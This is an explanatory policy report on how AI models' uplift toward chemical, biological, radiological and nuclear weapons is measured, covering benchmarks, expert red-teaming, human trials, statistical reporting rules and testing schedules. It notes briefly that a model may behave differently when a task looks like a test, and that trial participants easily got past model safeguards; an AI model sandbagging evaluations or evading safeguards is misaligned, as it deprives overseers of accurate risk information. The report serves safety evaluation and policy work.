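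The human scores below come from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The score for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from TakeOverBench, and the score for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *Section 2*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's system card.

| Test taker | Date | Score on the Virology Capabilities Test |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with internet search | 2025 | 5.1% |
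| Expert virologists without AI | 2025 | 22.2% |
| Novices with several AI models | 2025 | 27.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | 57.4% |

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR. On a similar test about human pathogens, experts scored 31 percent and mid-2025 models averaged 41 percent. On another about molecular biology, experts scored 32.5 percent and the best model scored 49 percent.

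These results are good evidence that a model knows what a specialist knows about fixing failed experiments, but weaker evidence that it can help a beginner. Experts wrote the questions in technical language and supplied the relevant details, and nobody has to carry out the model's advice. A beginner with a failed experiment may not know which details to mention, or may not notice when the answer is wrong.

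Scores on the same benchmark aren't always comparable. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection used only the 107 virology questions that don't need an image. A law that set a threshold on this benchmark would have to specify which questions count.

### Agent tasks on a computer

An AI agent can use software, read files and work through many steps without a person prompting each one. Agent tasks test whether a model can do a piece of work rather than answer questions about it, and graders score the finished product.

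*ABC-Bench*, released in June 2026, tests models on tasks that need both biology and programming. Leading models matched or exceeded human experts. In a separate demonstration, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then joined pieces of DNA. This matters because a robot can replace some of the manual skill that a novice lacks, although the user still needs access to one.

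Agents do worse when a task has no obvious next step. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five agents on 20 real decisions from drug-discovery and genomics laboratories. Each agent saw the records the laboratory had at the time and chose what to do next. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41 percent of the grading criteria, and Gemini 3.8 Flash met 18 percent.

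The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they had knowledge they had failed to use. A trained biologist could often supply such a hint and a novice couldn't, so the same model may help the biologist more. The results should be treated with some caution, because each agent tried each task only once and was graded against what the laboratory actually decided, so it could lose marks for a different but sensible choice. Reilly and colleagues also work for a start-up that is looking for partners in this kind of testing.

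OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published on November 6, 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks based on raw laboratory data. Many older benchmarks used images chosen for scientific papers, which tend to be clearer than what scientists ordinarily see.

Agent tasks are also one of the few ways to test for the upper capability levels, where a model would have to replace a rare specialist. In one such test, on predicting what biological sequences do, Mythos Preview did better on average than three-quarters of a group representing the top US specialists in machine learning for biology, but it didn't consistently reach the level of the best tenth. The work ends with a computer file, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether anyone could make what the file describes.

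### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model freely and judge how useful its answers would be to someone making a weapon. They can follow up on a suspicious answer, notice a small mistake that would ruin the work, and draw on knowledge that nobody would put in a published question set. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists red-teaming by experts and a separate exercise with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models.

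When specialists test a model by questioning it, the result is usually their expert opinion, sometimes with scores for accuracy or completeness. This can establish that the model has a dangerous capability, because one convincing demonstration is enough. But Gupta and colleagues argue that it can't by itself show how much a wider group of non-experts would gain, since there is no comparison group. Specialists also ask better questions than novices and may fill gaps in the answers without noticing.

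Experts also disagree with one another. In a study by Gupta and colleagues, at least four experts graded each attack plan without knowing whether its writer had used a model. If two scores differed by three or more points on an 11-point scale, the researchers brought in another reviewer. A company that relies on two or three experts has much less protection against one unusual opinion.

### Trials with written plans

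A controlled trial measures uplift directly, and the easiest task to give participants is writing a plan. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, while others also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). The indicator listed no such trial for the six other developers the institute reviewed in July 2025.

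Anthropic reported in May 2025 that the internet group scored 25 percent on average and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent, an uplift of about 2.5 times. With groups that small, a few unusually strong or weak participants could change the ratio considerably. A high score also doesn't mean that a plan would work. Anthropic said that even the best plan in an earlier trial, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, contained mistakes that would make it fail.

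As the models improved, Anthropic began testing whether they help people who are already skilled. Its late-2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5 with PhD-level biologists found an uplift of 1.97 times on a virology planning task. In the 2026 trial of Mythos Preview, plans made with the model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. *Section 2* reports average scores ranging from 0.27 without a model to 0.68 with Mythos Preview working as an agent. Another summary of Anthropic's results gives 0.37 for people without a model, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

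These trials are now one part of a broader judgment. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) draws on both human-run and automated tests. Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1, its level for known weapons, but not CB-2, its level for new ones.

Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger planning study, with 527 non-experts and a pre-release model. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. A second group never had the model, and a third had it from the start. This design separates help with writing a plan from help with improving one. For at least one weapon type, the two effects went in opposite directions, so a trial that tested only new plans could miss a model's help with improving existing ones.

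### Trials with computer-based biology

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions, sometimes with AI models and sometimes without. The other 47, who had some science and programming experience, typically did one longer task each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks. They could use models from several developers and compare the models' answers.

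Novices with models were correct just over 17 percent of the time after statistical adjustment, compared with about 5 percent for those with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues report this as a 4.16-fold uplift, with a 95 percent interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Nearly 90 percent reported no difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

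Participants gained nothing from models on one long virology task, scoring 53 percent with them and 58 percent without. Everyone had been given the key scientific paper, so no one needed a model to find it. A test can hide most of a model's contribution if its organizers do the hardest part for both groups.

On many tasks, the models scored higher alone than when novices used them. Novices sometimes rejected good answers or failed to ask for them. A trial therefore measures how much a model helps the people in it, which may be less than it could help a more practiced user.

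### The 153-person laboratory trial

The largest test of hands-on work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June 26 to August 22, 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests.

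Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks: measuring small amounts of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring genetic material. Together, these tasks modeled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and the inventory included materials they didn't need. Participants could try each task as often as they liked, and the people assessing their samples didn't know who had used AI.

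The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 percent) did so, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). The difference was far from statistically significant.

The trial had too few successes to rule out that the models helped. Two more in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8 percent. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, which ran the trial, also explains that so few completions leave the main result uncertain.

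The other results were mildly positive. On the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant among all participants, but it was among the 128 who attended regularly. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group did better on 21 of them.

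Hong and colleagues then combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That interval runs from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling, although they put the probability that AI helped at 85.5 percent. They chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew that few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance. If a law required a report when AI doubled novices' success, this trial would not clearly show whether a report was due.

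### What held the novices back

Participants with models sent them 23 prompts a day on average, but heavier users didn't do better on the cell-growing task. Forty percent never uploaded an image, which would have let a model look at their work. Participants with and without models both said YouTube was the most helpful resource. Those with models became less convinced over time that AI was helping them.

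One explanation is that text can't easily teach manual skill, and another is that the advice was wrong. Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research institute RAND examined the second explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, November 6, 2026). They used participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks to reconstruct what happened on the DNA task.

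Before doing that task by hand, participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to join and how. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original study counted 56 as having requested the right ones. But many had requested several pieces, and according to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four chose the wrong method. The remaining 29 had a plan that could work, and 12 of them succeeded.

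The success rate for the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41 percent, rather than 21 percent (12 of 56). That would make lack of manual skill a smaller obstacle than it first appeared, at least on this task. But the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory, so the others might not have matched their success rate even with a corrected plan.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts. They expect future trials to find more uplift. Their evidence concerns the quality of the models' advice and does not show whether novices who use it do better in a laboratory. No finished laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by early December. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes Reflection's laboratory trials as at an early stage.

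### Why the trials disagree

The 4.16-fold uplift on a computer and the 1.42-fold uplift in a laboratory differ partly because the two studies calculated uplift differently. Zhang and colleagues compared odds (successes divided by failures), while Hong and colleagues compared success rates. As a ratio of success rates, the computer study's rise from 5 to 17 percent is about 3.4-fold, which is still well above the laboratory estimate.

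The tasks people were given explain more of the difference in results. A novice answering a written question can get full marks by copying a good answer from the model. In a laboratory, the novice has to understand the answer, find the right materials and follow it without spoiling the sample. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, similarly suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

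Written plans fall in between. They can cover a whole project, but graders give credit for sound parts even if another part would make the project fail, whereas a laboratory sample either passes or doesn't. Similarly, Hong and colleagues could see the benefit of AI more clearly in the 22 smaller steps than in the three core tasks because people got credit for partial progress.

Anthropic's recent trials tested PhD-level biologists, who can recognize bad advice and ask about it, while the laboratory trial tested beginners. Mythos Preview is also newer than the models the beginners could use. The 2025 laboratory result therefore can't rule out a large uplift from a 2026 model, but Anthropic's trials were done on paper, so they can't confirm that the uplift would occur in a laboratory.

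### From a test score to a weapon

Scientists often call skill learned by doing "tacit knowledge". For example, an experienced biologist may notice that cells look unhealthy without being able to explain exactly how they can tell. A question benchmark doesn't test whether a user can acquire that judgment, and even a realistic laboratory test covers only part of a weapons project.

But tacit skill is harder to learn for some tasks than for others. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be hard because it takes tacit skill, yet more than half of the people without AI managed it. Some combination of videos, practice and unlimited attempts was enough. A rule based on the assumption that novices can never learn laboratory skills would have weak evidence behind it.

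The trial supplied the building, equipment and ingredients, which an actual attacker would have to find without alerting a supplier or the police. An AI model might help with some of that, but the trial couldn't measure that help. Participants also did the tasks separately and never had to complete a whole project.

When a project has many steps, a small improvement at each one can greatly raise the chance of completing the project. Suppose a project has eight steps and a group has a 70 percent chance of completing each one. Its chance of completing all eight is 0.7^8, or about 6 percent. If a model raises the chance at every step to 80 percent, the overall chance rises to 0.8^8, or about 17 percent, nearly three times as high. But if the group can't obtain one essential material, its chance stays at zero however much the model helps with the other steps.

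Real steps are less independent than this, because an early mistake can affect every later step and a group can often try again. Still, the calculation shows why testing only one step can mislead. Such a test might miss a model that helps a little with every step, or exaggerate the danger of one that helps a lot with a step that groups could already complete.

Forecasters also expect laboratory uplift to translate only partly into real attacks. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Nobody can check that estimate directly, and there is reason to be cautious about it. Before forecasters in the same project learned the results of the 2025 trial, they had expected 27 percent of the AI group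 to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual share.

### Chemical, radiological and nuclear tests

Public testing focuses mostly on biology. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the sections on chemical, radiological and nuclear risks all begin on the same page, while the biological tests take up about twelve pages. Anthropic gave biology similar prominence in its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public question set that Li and colleagues released in 2024, has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, but none on radiological or nuclear weapons.

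The study by Gupta and colleagues is unusual because it applied a similar method to all four weapon types. Experts rated the model's instruction in each plan and estimated the chance that the plan would lead to a weapon being delivered. For each weapon type, the table gives the lowest of the experts' average estimates.

| Weapon type | Plans with expert-level instruction from the model | Estimated chance of weapon delivery | Material uplift confirmed |
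|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | No |

The model gave expert-level instruction least often in biology, the field that developers test most. Another model might show a different pattern, but a good biology score can't replace tests for the other weapons.

**Chemical testing** relies heavily on people. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists human-run tests for both chemical and biological risks, but automated tests only for biology. For Mythos Preview, two experts with experience in defense against chemical weapons did the chemical red-teaming, according to *Section 2*. A regulator would find their assessment harder to repeat than a question benchmark.

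In the planning study, the model improved some operational parts of chemical plans, such as how to avoid detection, when participants revised what they had already written, but it didn't improve the technical parts. A test that covered only chemistry would have missed this improvement. It would also give little evidence of whether someone could obtain controlled ingredients or handle them safely.

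**Radiological testing** has the clearest positive result, but also the least public evidence to compare it with. In the first study, the model helped people write technically better plans from scratch. The developers then trained it on examples of the dangerous requests and updated their filters. When the study was repeated, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds, though this second result doesn't show what it could do before the changes.

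However, nobody carried out these plans. Designing a radiological weapon may also be easier than obtaining the radioactive material. Experts reading a plan can estimate whether its writer would manage to obtain the material, but they can't observe this as they could observe someone growing cells.

**Help with nuclear weapons** is hardest to test in public because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. The nuclear scenario in the planning study covered acquiring and moving nuclear material, not designing or building a bomb, and included no estimate of mass casualties. Lawmakers can therefore learn very little about a model's help with weapon design from the finding of no material uplift in that scenario.

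Government specialists can directly test what information about weapons a model can provide. In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, to assess its models. Staff with security clearances can check a model's answers against classified information, and the company can give them a version with fewer safeguards.

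In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it and the NNSA had developed a classifier to distinguish worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones. It was 96 percent accurate in preliminary tests, but that figure does not measure how much the model could help someone design a weapon. Publishing a score for that could reveal which answers were correct, so outsiders may have to rely on a summary from officials who have seen the tests.

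## When does a test result count as crossing the threshold?

A trial produces an estimate of uplift with a range around it, but a reporting law requires a yes-or-no answer. For a typical task in the 153-person laboratory trial, the estimate was 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes values both below and above a legal threshold of 2.

### A rule based on probability

The main measure that *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends is the uplift ratio, U. If the law sets the threshold at U*, the simplest rule would require a report whenever the estimate of U is above U*.

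That rule works badly near the level, because the estimate depends partly on who happens to take part. If a model's true uplift is exactly 2, about half of all trials will give an estimate above 2. Factories face the same problem when they check a production process against a quality limit. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) calls decisions at the limit "effectively random" and proposes judging a process by the probability that it falls short.

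A reporting law could use a similar rule:

report if P(U > U* | data) > a

A developer must report when, given the trial's results, there is a probability greater than a that the true uplift exceeds the legal level, U*. The law would have to set both U* and a.

We can apply the rule to the laboratory trial by treating the uplift ratio as lognormal, which means its logarithm follows a bell curve. The ends of the 95 percent interval, 0.74 and 2.62, have natural logarithms of about −0.30 and 0.96, so the middle of the curve is at 0.33. The interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so one standard deviation is 0.32. The logarithm of 2 is 0.69, which is about 1.1 standard deviations above the middle, and about 13 percent of the curve lies above that point.

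There is therefore about a 13 percent chance that the uplift exceeds 2. That would require a report under a rule with a = 10 percent, but not under a "more likely than not" rule, where a = 50 percent. The bell curve is an approximation, but it gives an 85 percent chance that the models helped at all, close to the 85.5 percent that Hong and colleagues calculated.

The estimated uplift for completing all three core tasks was 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. The table uses the same method for both estimates.

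| Level in the law (U*) | Chance that uplift exceeds it on a typical task | Chance that uplift exceeds it on the three core tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 41% | 30% |
| 2 | 13% | 7% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.3% |

Centering the curve on the published estimate of 1.32 would raise the 7 percent to 9 percent, which is still below 10. The same trial would therefore require a report if the law used the result for a typical task, but not if it used the result for the three core tasks. A regulation has to specify the outcome and the method of analysis before the trial starts, or a developer could choose whichever analysis let it avoid reporting.

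The kind of test matters even more. The computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues found a 4.16-fold uplift, and the same calculation gives a more than 99 percent chance that uplift exceeds 2. That trial used several models of the same generation as the laboratory trial, but it compared odds rather than success rates. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing uplift from written, computer-based and laboratory studies. A law would need a separate level for each kind of test.

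It might also need separate levels for different users. According to the same review, well-resourced groups would probably get less relative uplift because they can already do more, but even a modest gain could matter more to them. An uplift of 1.3 might deserve a report if the users were trained specialists with a laboratory, but not if they were beginners.

### How many people a trial needs

Recruiting more people narrows the range. The number needed in each group to detect a rise in the success rate from p₁ to p₂ is approximately:

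n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The two z values depend on how often researchers will let the trial be wrong. They commonly accept a 5 percent chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist, which makes z₁ 1.96. They also commonly aim for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that exists (known as power), which makes z₂ 0.84.

In the laboratory trial, 6.6 percent of the people without AI completed the core tasks, so double that rate would be 13.2 percent. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.1762 ÷ 0.004356, or just under 320 people per group, about four times as many per group as the trial had. At the same cost per person, a trial that size would cost about $8 million rather than $1.9 million.

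A trial needs fewer people when the task is easier or the effect is larger. Detecting a doubling from 20 to 40 percent takes about 80 people per group, and Hong and colleagues had expected similar success rates. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study might need to detect. Even with 95 percent power, detecting a rise from 6.6 to 33 percent takes only about 53 people per group. The laboratory trial was therefore large enough to detect a fivefold uplift but far too small to detect a doubling, so the level of uplift that lawmakers choose largely determines how large a conclusive test must be.

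Researchers disagree about which mistake to guard against. Vaccaro and colleagues want 95 percent power because overlooking a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm. Detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent with that power takes about 525 people per group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives more weight to avoiding false positives, which it says set bad precedents in a young field. It allows only a 0.5 percent chance of a false positive for new claims, so detecting the same doubling would take about 540 people per group at 80 percent power. Meeting both standards would take about 800 per group.

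Vaccaro and colleagues' priority suits a confidential report better because officials can drop a mistaken warning after a second test. The stricter standard makes more sense for a published scientific claim or an order that keeps a model off the market.

Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a model is safe. They want anyone claiming that a model is safe to show that its uplift lies within limits set in advance. The laboratory trial could not support a claim that uplift was below 2, because its range extended to 2.62.

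A very small trial can show which steps a model helps with, but it can't support a ratio that decides a company's legal duty. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) had ten participants, five in each group, and acknowledges that this was too few for statistically significant results. It argues that researchers should concentrate on how uplift happens.

If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, Vaccaro and colleagues treat the ratio as infinite and say the model deserves the highest scrutiny, because it seems to make an impossible task possible. That makes sense if the task really was impossible, but a small group can have no successes by chance. If 6.6 percent of people can do the task unaided, there is about a 50 percent chance that nobody in a group of ten will succeed (0.934^10). A rule should require a minimum group size before treating zero successes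 as evidence of a new capability.

### Setting the probability from the costs of error

Lawmakers can derive a from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed the level. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, and let M be the cost of missing a real crossing. If the developer reports, the expected cost of error is (1 − p) × F. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × M. Reporting is the cheaper choice when:

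p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a missed crossing and a false alarm are equally harmful, the developer should report when the chance of a crossing is above 50 percent. If a missed crossing is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the developer should report above 10 percent. For the 13 percent chance in the laboratory trial, a report is worthwhile if a missed crossing is more than about 6.7 times as harmful as a false alarm.

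A lawmaker who favors a "more likely than not" rule therefore treats an unnecessary confidential report and a missed weapons capability as equally bad. That is hard to defend, even though M includes only the harm that officials could have prevented with the report, not all the harm from an attack. If no agency would act on the warning, M is close to zero and the report isn't worth requiring.

The formula also shows why a law can require less evidence for a report than for halting a release. Suppose that missing a real crossing costs $90 million in either case. If a needless report costs $10 million in staff time and extra testing, the cut-off for reporting is 10 percent. If a needless halt costs the company $90 million in lost sales, the cut-off for a halt is 50 percent. A 13 percent chance that a model has crossed the threshold would then justify a report but not a halt.

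This is a reason for the buffer that Hastings-Woodhouse recommends between the two thresholds. Drafters could also create it by setting different levels of uplift, such as 1.5 for a report and 3 for a halt. That method is easier to explain to the public, but it doesn't settle what to do with an uncertain result.

A serious drawback of a low cut-off is that too many reports can bury the important ones. Suppose an office receives 60 reports a year, each about a model with a 10 percent chance of having crossed the threshold. About six of the models will have crossed it. If the office has the staff to investigate only ten reports and chooses them at random, it will probably find just one of the six. Each extra report takes attention from the others, so the harm from a false alarm, F, isn't fixed, and the right cut-off rises as F does.

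The drawback is less severe if each report states the estimated probability, so that officials can start with the highest instead of choosing at random. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests stating who took part, what access they had to AI, what the comparison was, how long the study lasted, and the size of the effect and its range. A developer could also send one report for several nearly identical versions of a model. If the office still couldn't keep up, raising *a* would be better than leaving reports unread.

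### The threshold exceedance framework

In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues published the most detailed attempt yet to set a decision rule for all four weapon types before running a study. Their threshold exceedance framework begins by defining who counts as a non-expert. Except in the nuclear study, it excludes people with no technical training, on the grounds that they couldn't act on a model's instructions. It also excludes people with more advanced training, on the grounds that they could already plan an attack. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 participants.

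The researchers then specify the type of weapon, the minimum number of casualties, and the stages each plan must cover, such as obtaining materials, delivering the weapon and avoiding detection. In the framework, a model's help with new plans is generative uplift, and its help with revising existing plans is revisionist uplift.

Technical experts grade each stage for accuracy and completeness and estimate its chance of success. They assume that the earlier stages succeeded, so that a hopeless first stage doesn't hide the model's help with a later one. Experts on terrorism and crime estimate the chance that security forces would stop the attacker and the chance that the attacker would manage the non-scientific work.

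Under the main test, a model gives material uplift if the improvement in scores on at least one measure meets two conditions. The difference must be statistically significant at the 5 percent level after a Bonferroni correction, which makes the standard stricter as the number of comparisons grows. The gain must also be at least 10 percent of the scale, which is one point on an 11-point scale or 10 percentage points on a probability. Both conditions must hold for new plans and for revised ones.

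The full framework adds three more criteria, and a model must meet all of them:

- Experts must rate the model's instruction as expert-level in at least 10 percent of the sample.
- The model must give scientific or technical instruction in more than 70 percent of the plans made with it.
- The plans must be reliable enough, which the researchers judge by comparing them with past plots.

The model met both instruction criteria for all four weapon types, so these criteria did little to distinguish between them. It gave technical instruction in 96 to 98 percent of plans, and Gupta and colleagues call expert-level instruction a baseline capability. The outcome depended on material uplift and reliability, and only radiological plans met both.

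The researchers set the reliability thresholds from the share of known plots that led to weapon use or mass casualties. They then took the lower of the two expert groups' average estimates for the plans made with the model.

| Weapon type | Threshold for delivering the weapon | Estimate for plans made with the model | Threshold for mass casualties | Estimate for plans made with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
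| Chemical | 55% | 11% | 3% | 11% |
| Biological | 26% | 7% | 4% | 2.6% |
| Radiological | 7% | 23% | 2% | 21% |
| Nuclear (acquiring and moving material) | 17% | 8% | Not assessed | Not assessed |

This is a strange way to set a warning level, because the threshold is highest for the weapons that attackers have most often managed to use. Attackers used a chemical agent in 214 of 387 known chemical plots (55 percent), so the chemical threshold is high. They used a radiological weapon in only 3 of 42 radiological plots (7 percent), so that threshold is low. Plans with a 23 percent chance of delivery therefore exceed the radiological threshold but would have fallen below the chemical and biological ones.

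The reliability test also doesn't measure uplift, because it compares plans made with the model against past plots rather than against plans made without the model. Some of the historical data is also sparse. No radiological plot in the data caused 100 casualties, and the 2 percent threshold comes from a single case with 50 casualties.

The radiological finding is less certain than a simple "yes" suggests. The rule requires gains in both new and revised plans, but Gupta and colleagues describe significant technical gains only in new ones. The technical experts estimated that, with the model's help, new plans had an average 28 percent chance of delivery and revised plans 17 percent. The revised plans may still have improved, since the two groups had different starting points.

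Using the whole framework as a reporting trigger would probably produce reports too late. The model's help with operational parts of revised chemical plans came close to the threshold but still counted as no material uplift. Under the cost rule, a result that close could justify a confidential report.

The framework would work better as a second stage, after a cheaper test has raised concern. OpenAI already uses indicative thresholds. Stelling and colleagues quote its definition of these as performance levels chosen in advance to show that a model may have reached a capability threshold. A law could require a report when a model reaches an indicative threshold and reserve stronger action for a confirmed result.

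Gupta and colleagues expect the scoring and thresholds to need adjustment as models improve. Participants had ten hours over two days, while a real attacker might have months, though the graders made some allowance for this. The framework also leaves out specialists, so it can't show whether a model speeds up a trained team, a case Moran's bill may well cover.

### Why tests can understate capability

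These rules work only if the test reveals what the model can do, and weak prompting is one reason it might not. Participants in the laboratory trial had four hours of general training in using AI, and their use of the models over eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. A determined attacker might practice for longer or connect the model to software that the participants didn't have.

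The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and to give the model tools similar to those its users are expected to have. Testers may also have to adjust the model's instructions, train it further or give it more computing power to reason.

Safeguards can lower a model's score in a way that is easy to miss. Suppose a model can answer 60 percent of the questions in a test but refuses 30 percent of all questions at random. If graders mark refusals as wrong, the model scores only 42 percent. The chapter calls for access to a version with minimal safeguards and enough engineering help to find refusals that have lowered the results.

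A model can also become more useful after its test, through further training, new tools or more skilled users. The technology changed even during the eight-week laboratory trial, as new models from OpenAI and Anthropic became available to participants.

Finally, a model may behave differently when a task looks like a test, in which case a low score would be poor evidence of what the model could do in ordinary use. The chapter requires developers to minimize this risk. General precautions include making tests resemble ordinary work and distrusting a low score that doesn't fit the model's other results.

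The chapter requires a **safety margin** to allow for errors of this kind whenever a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for possible later improvements, weak testing and safeguards that fail, but the chapter doesn't say how large it should be.

Suppose testers think that a better-prepared group would have achieved 20 percent more uplift than the laboratory trial found. Increasing every uplift value on the curve by 20 percent raises the chance that uplift exceeds 2 from 13 to 29 percent. Lowering the legal level from 2 to about 1.67 would have the same effect.

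Margins can also add up unnoticed. Suppose a law sets the reporting level at 1.5 to leave a buffer before a halt, adds a 20 percent safety margin, and requires a report when the probability of crossing the resulting threshold reaches 10 percent. With a trial as imprecise as the one by Hong and colleagues, a developer would have to report any model with an estimated uplift above 0.83. That would include a model that seemed to reduce people's success by a sixth. Lawmakers should choose the three numbers together and check what test result would lead to a report.

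### When to test

Developers should start testing during training, because theft and misuse by staff can happen before release, and new abilities can surprise even the developer. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends reports at regular intervals, each time computing power increases by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed capability.

Company policies suggest how often to test. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, as of September 2025 OpenAI ran evaluations after every doubling of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in efficiency. Anthropic tested after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after a sixfold one. Between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, OpenAI's schedule gives three tests and the other two give one each. Companies have since revised their policies, so these intervals may no longer apply.

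Tests during training have to be quick, so the European Commission's chapter lets developers use lighter ones, such as automated question sets, at points they choose in advance. A bad result can lead to a fuller assessment.

A reporting law that aims at early warning should require the next weapons test before staff start using the model widely, in addition to a test before release. The chapter mentions user access as one possible point for a light test, but it allows the first full assessment to wait until just before the model goes on the market.

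Developers should run the fullest test before release, with safeguards both on and off. Including a human trial makes this harder to schedule, because eight weeks of laboratory work can take longer than the final stage of development. A developer could run the trial on a nearly finished model, then use quicker tests to check that the final version isn't much more capable.

A major change after release should require a new test. Under the chapter, a developer that deliberately changes a model enough to undermine its earlier safety case must finish a full reassessment before the new version reaches the market. Such changes include further training, new tools and more computing power for reasoning. A better testing method can also require an updated assessment, even if the model hasn't changed, because it may show that the earlier result was too low.

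Nobody can run a large human trial at each of these points. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using the results of past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. A developer would then run a human trial only as an occasional check or when the predicted uplift was above a set level. But there are few past trials, and they used different tasks, people and scoring. For now, developers have good reason to run a trial when the predicted uplift is high, but a low prediction is weak evidence that a trial is unnecessary.

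## How can a threshold be kept current?

A reporting threshold can go out of date as tests become too easy, models gain abilities after release, and free tools improve until a new model seems to add little. Each problem needs a different fix, and most laws and bills let officials make only some of these fixes.

### Tests that every model passes

A test saturates when the leading models all score too close to the maximum to be distinguished. A legal threshold can stop being useful much sooner. Suppose a rule written in early 2025 had required a report on any model that beat expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, more than twice the experts' score. Models could still score much higher on the test, but officials would learn nothing from a report that another model had beaten the experts. Scores can also rise without any gain in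 ability if the test questions get into a model's training data.

Officials can switch to a harder test, but they also have to convert the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60 percent on the old test, and officials run three existing models on both tests. The models score 40, 60 and 80 percent on the old test and 10, 25 and 45 percent on the new one. The matching threshold on the new test is 25 percent. If officials kept it at 60 percent, the two models that used to need a report would no longer need one, and the reporting duty would be weakened without a public decision.

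The US Commerce Department once made this kind of conversion for computer export limits. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), officials converted several limits by finding a chip that matched the old limit, calculating its score under the new formula and rounding up. One old limit roughly matched Intel's 386 chip, so the 386's score under the new formula became the new limit.

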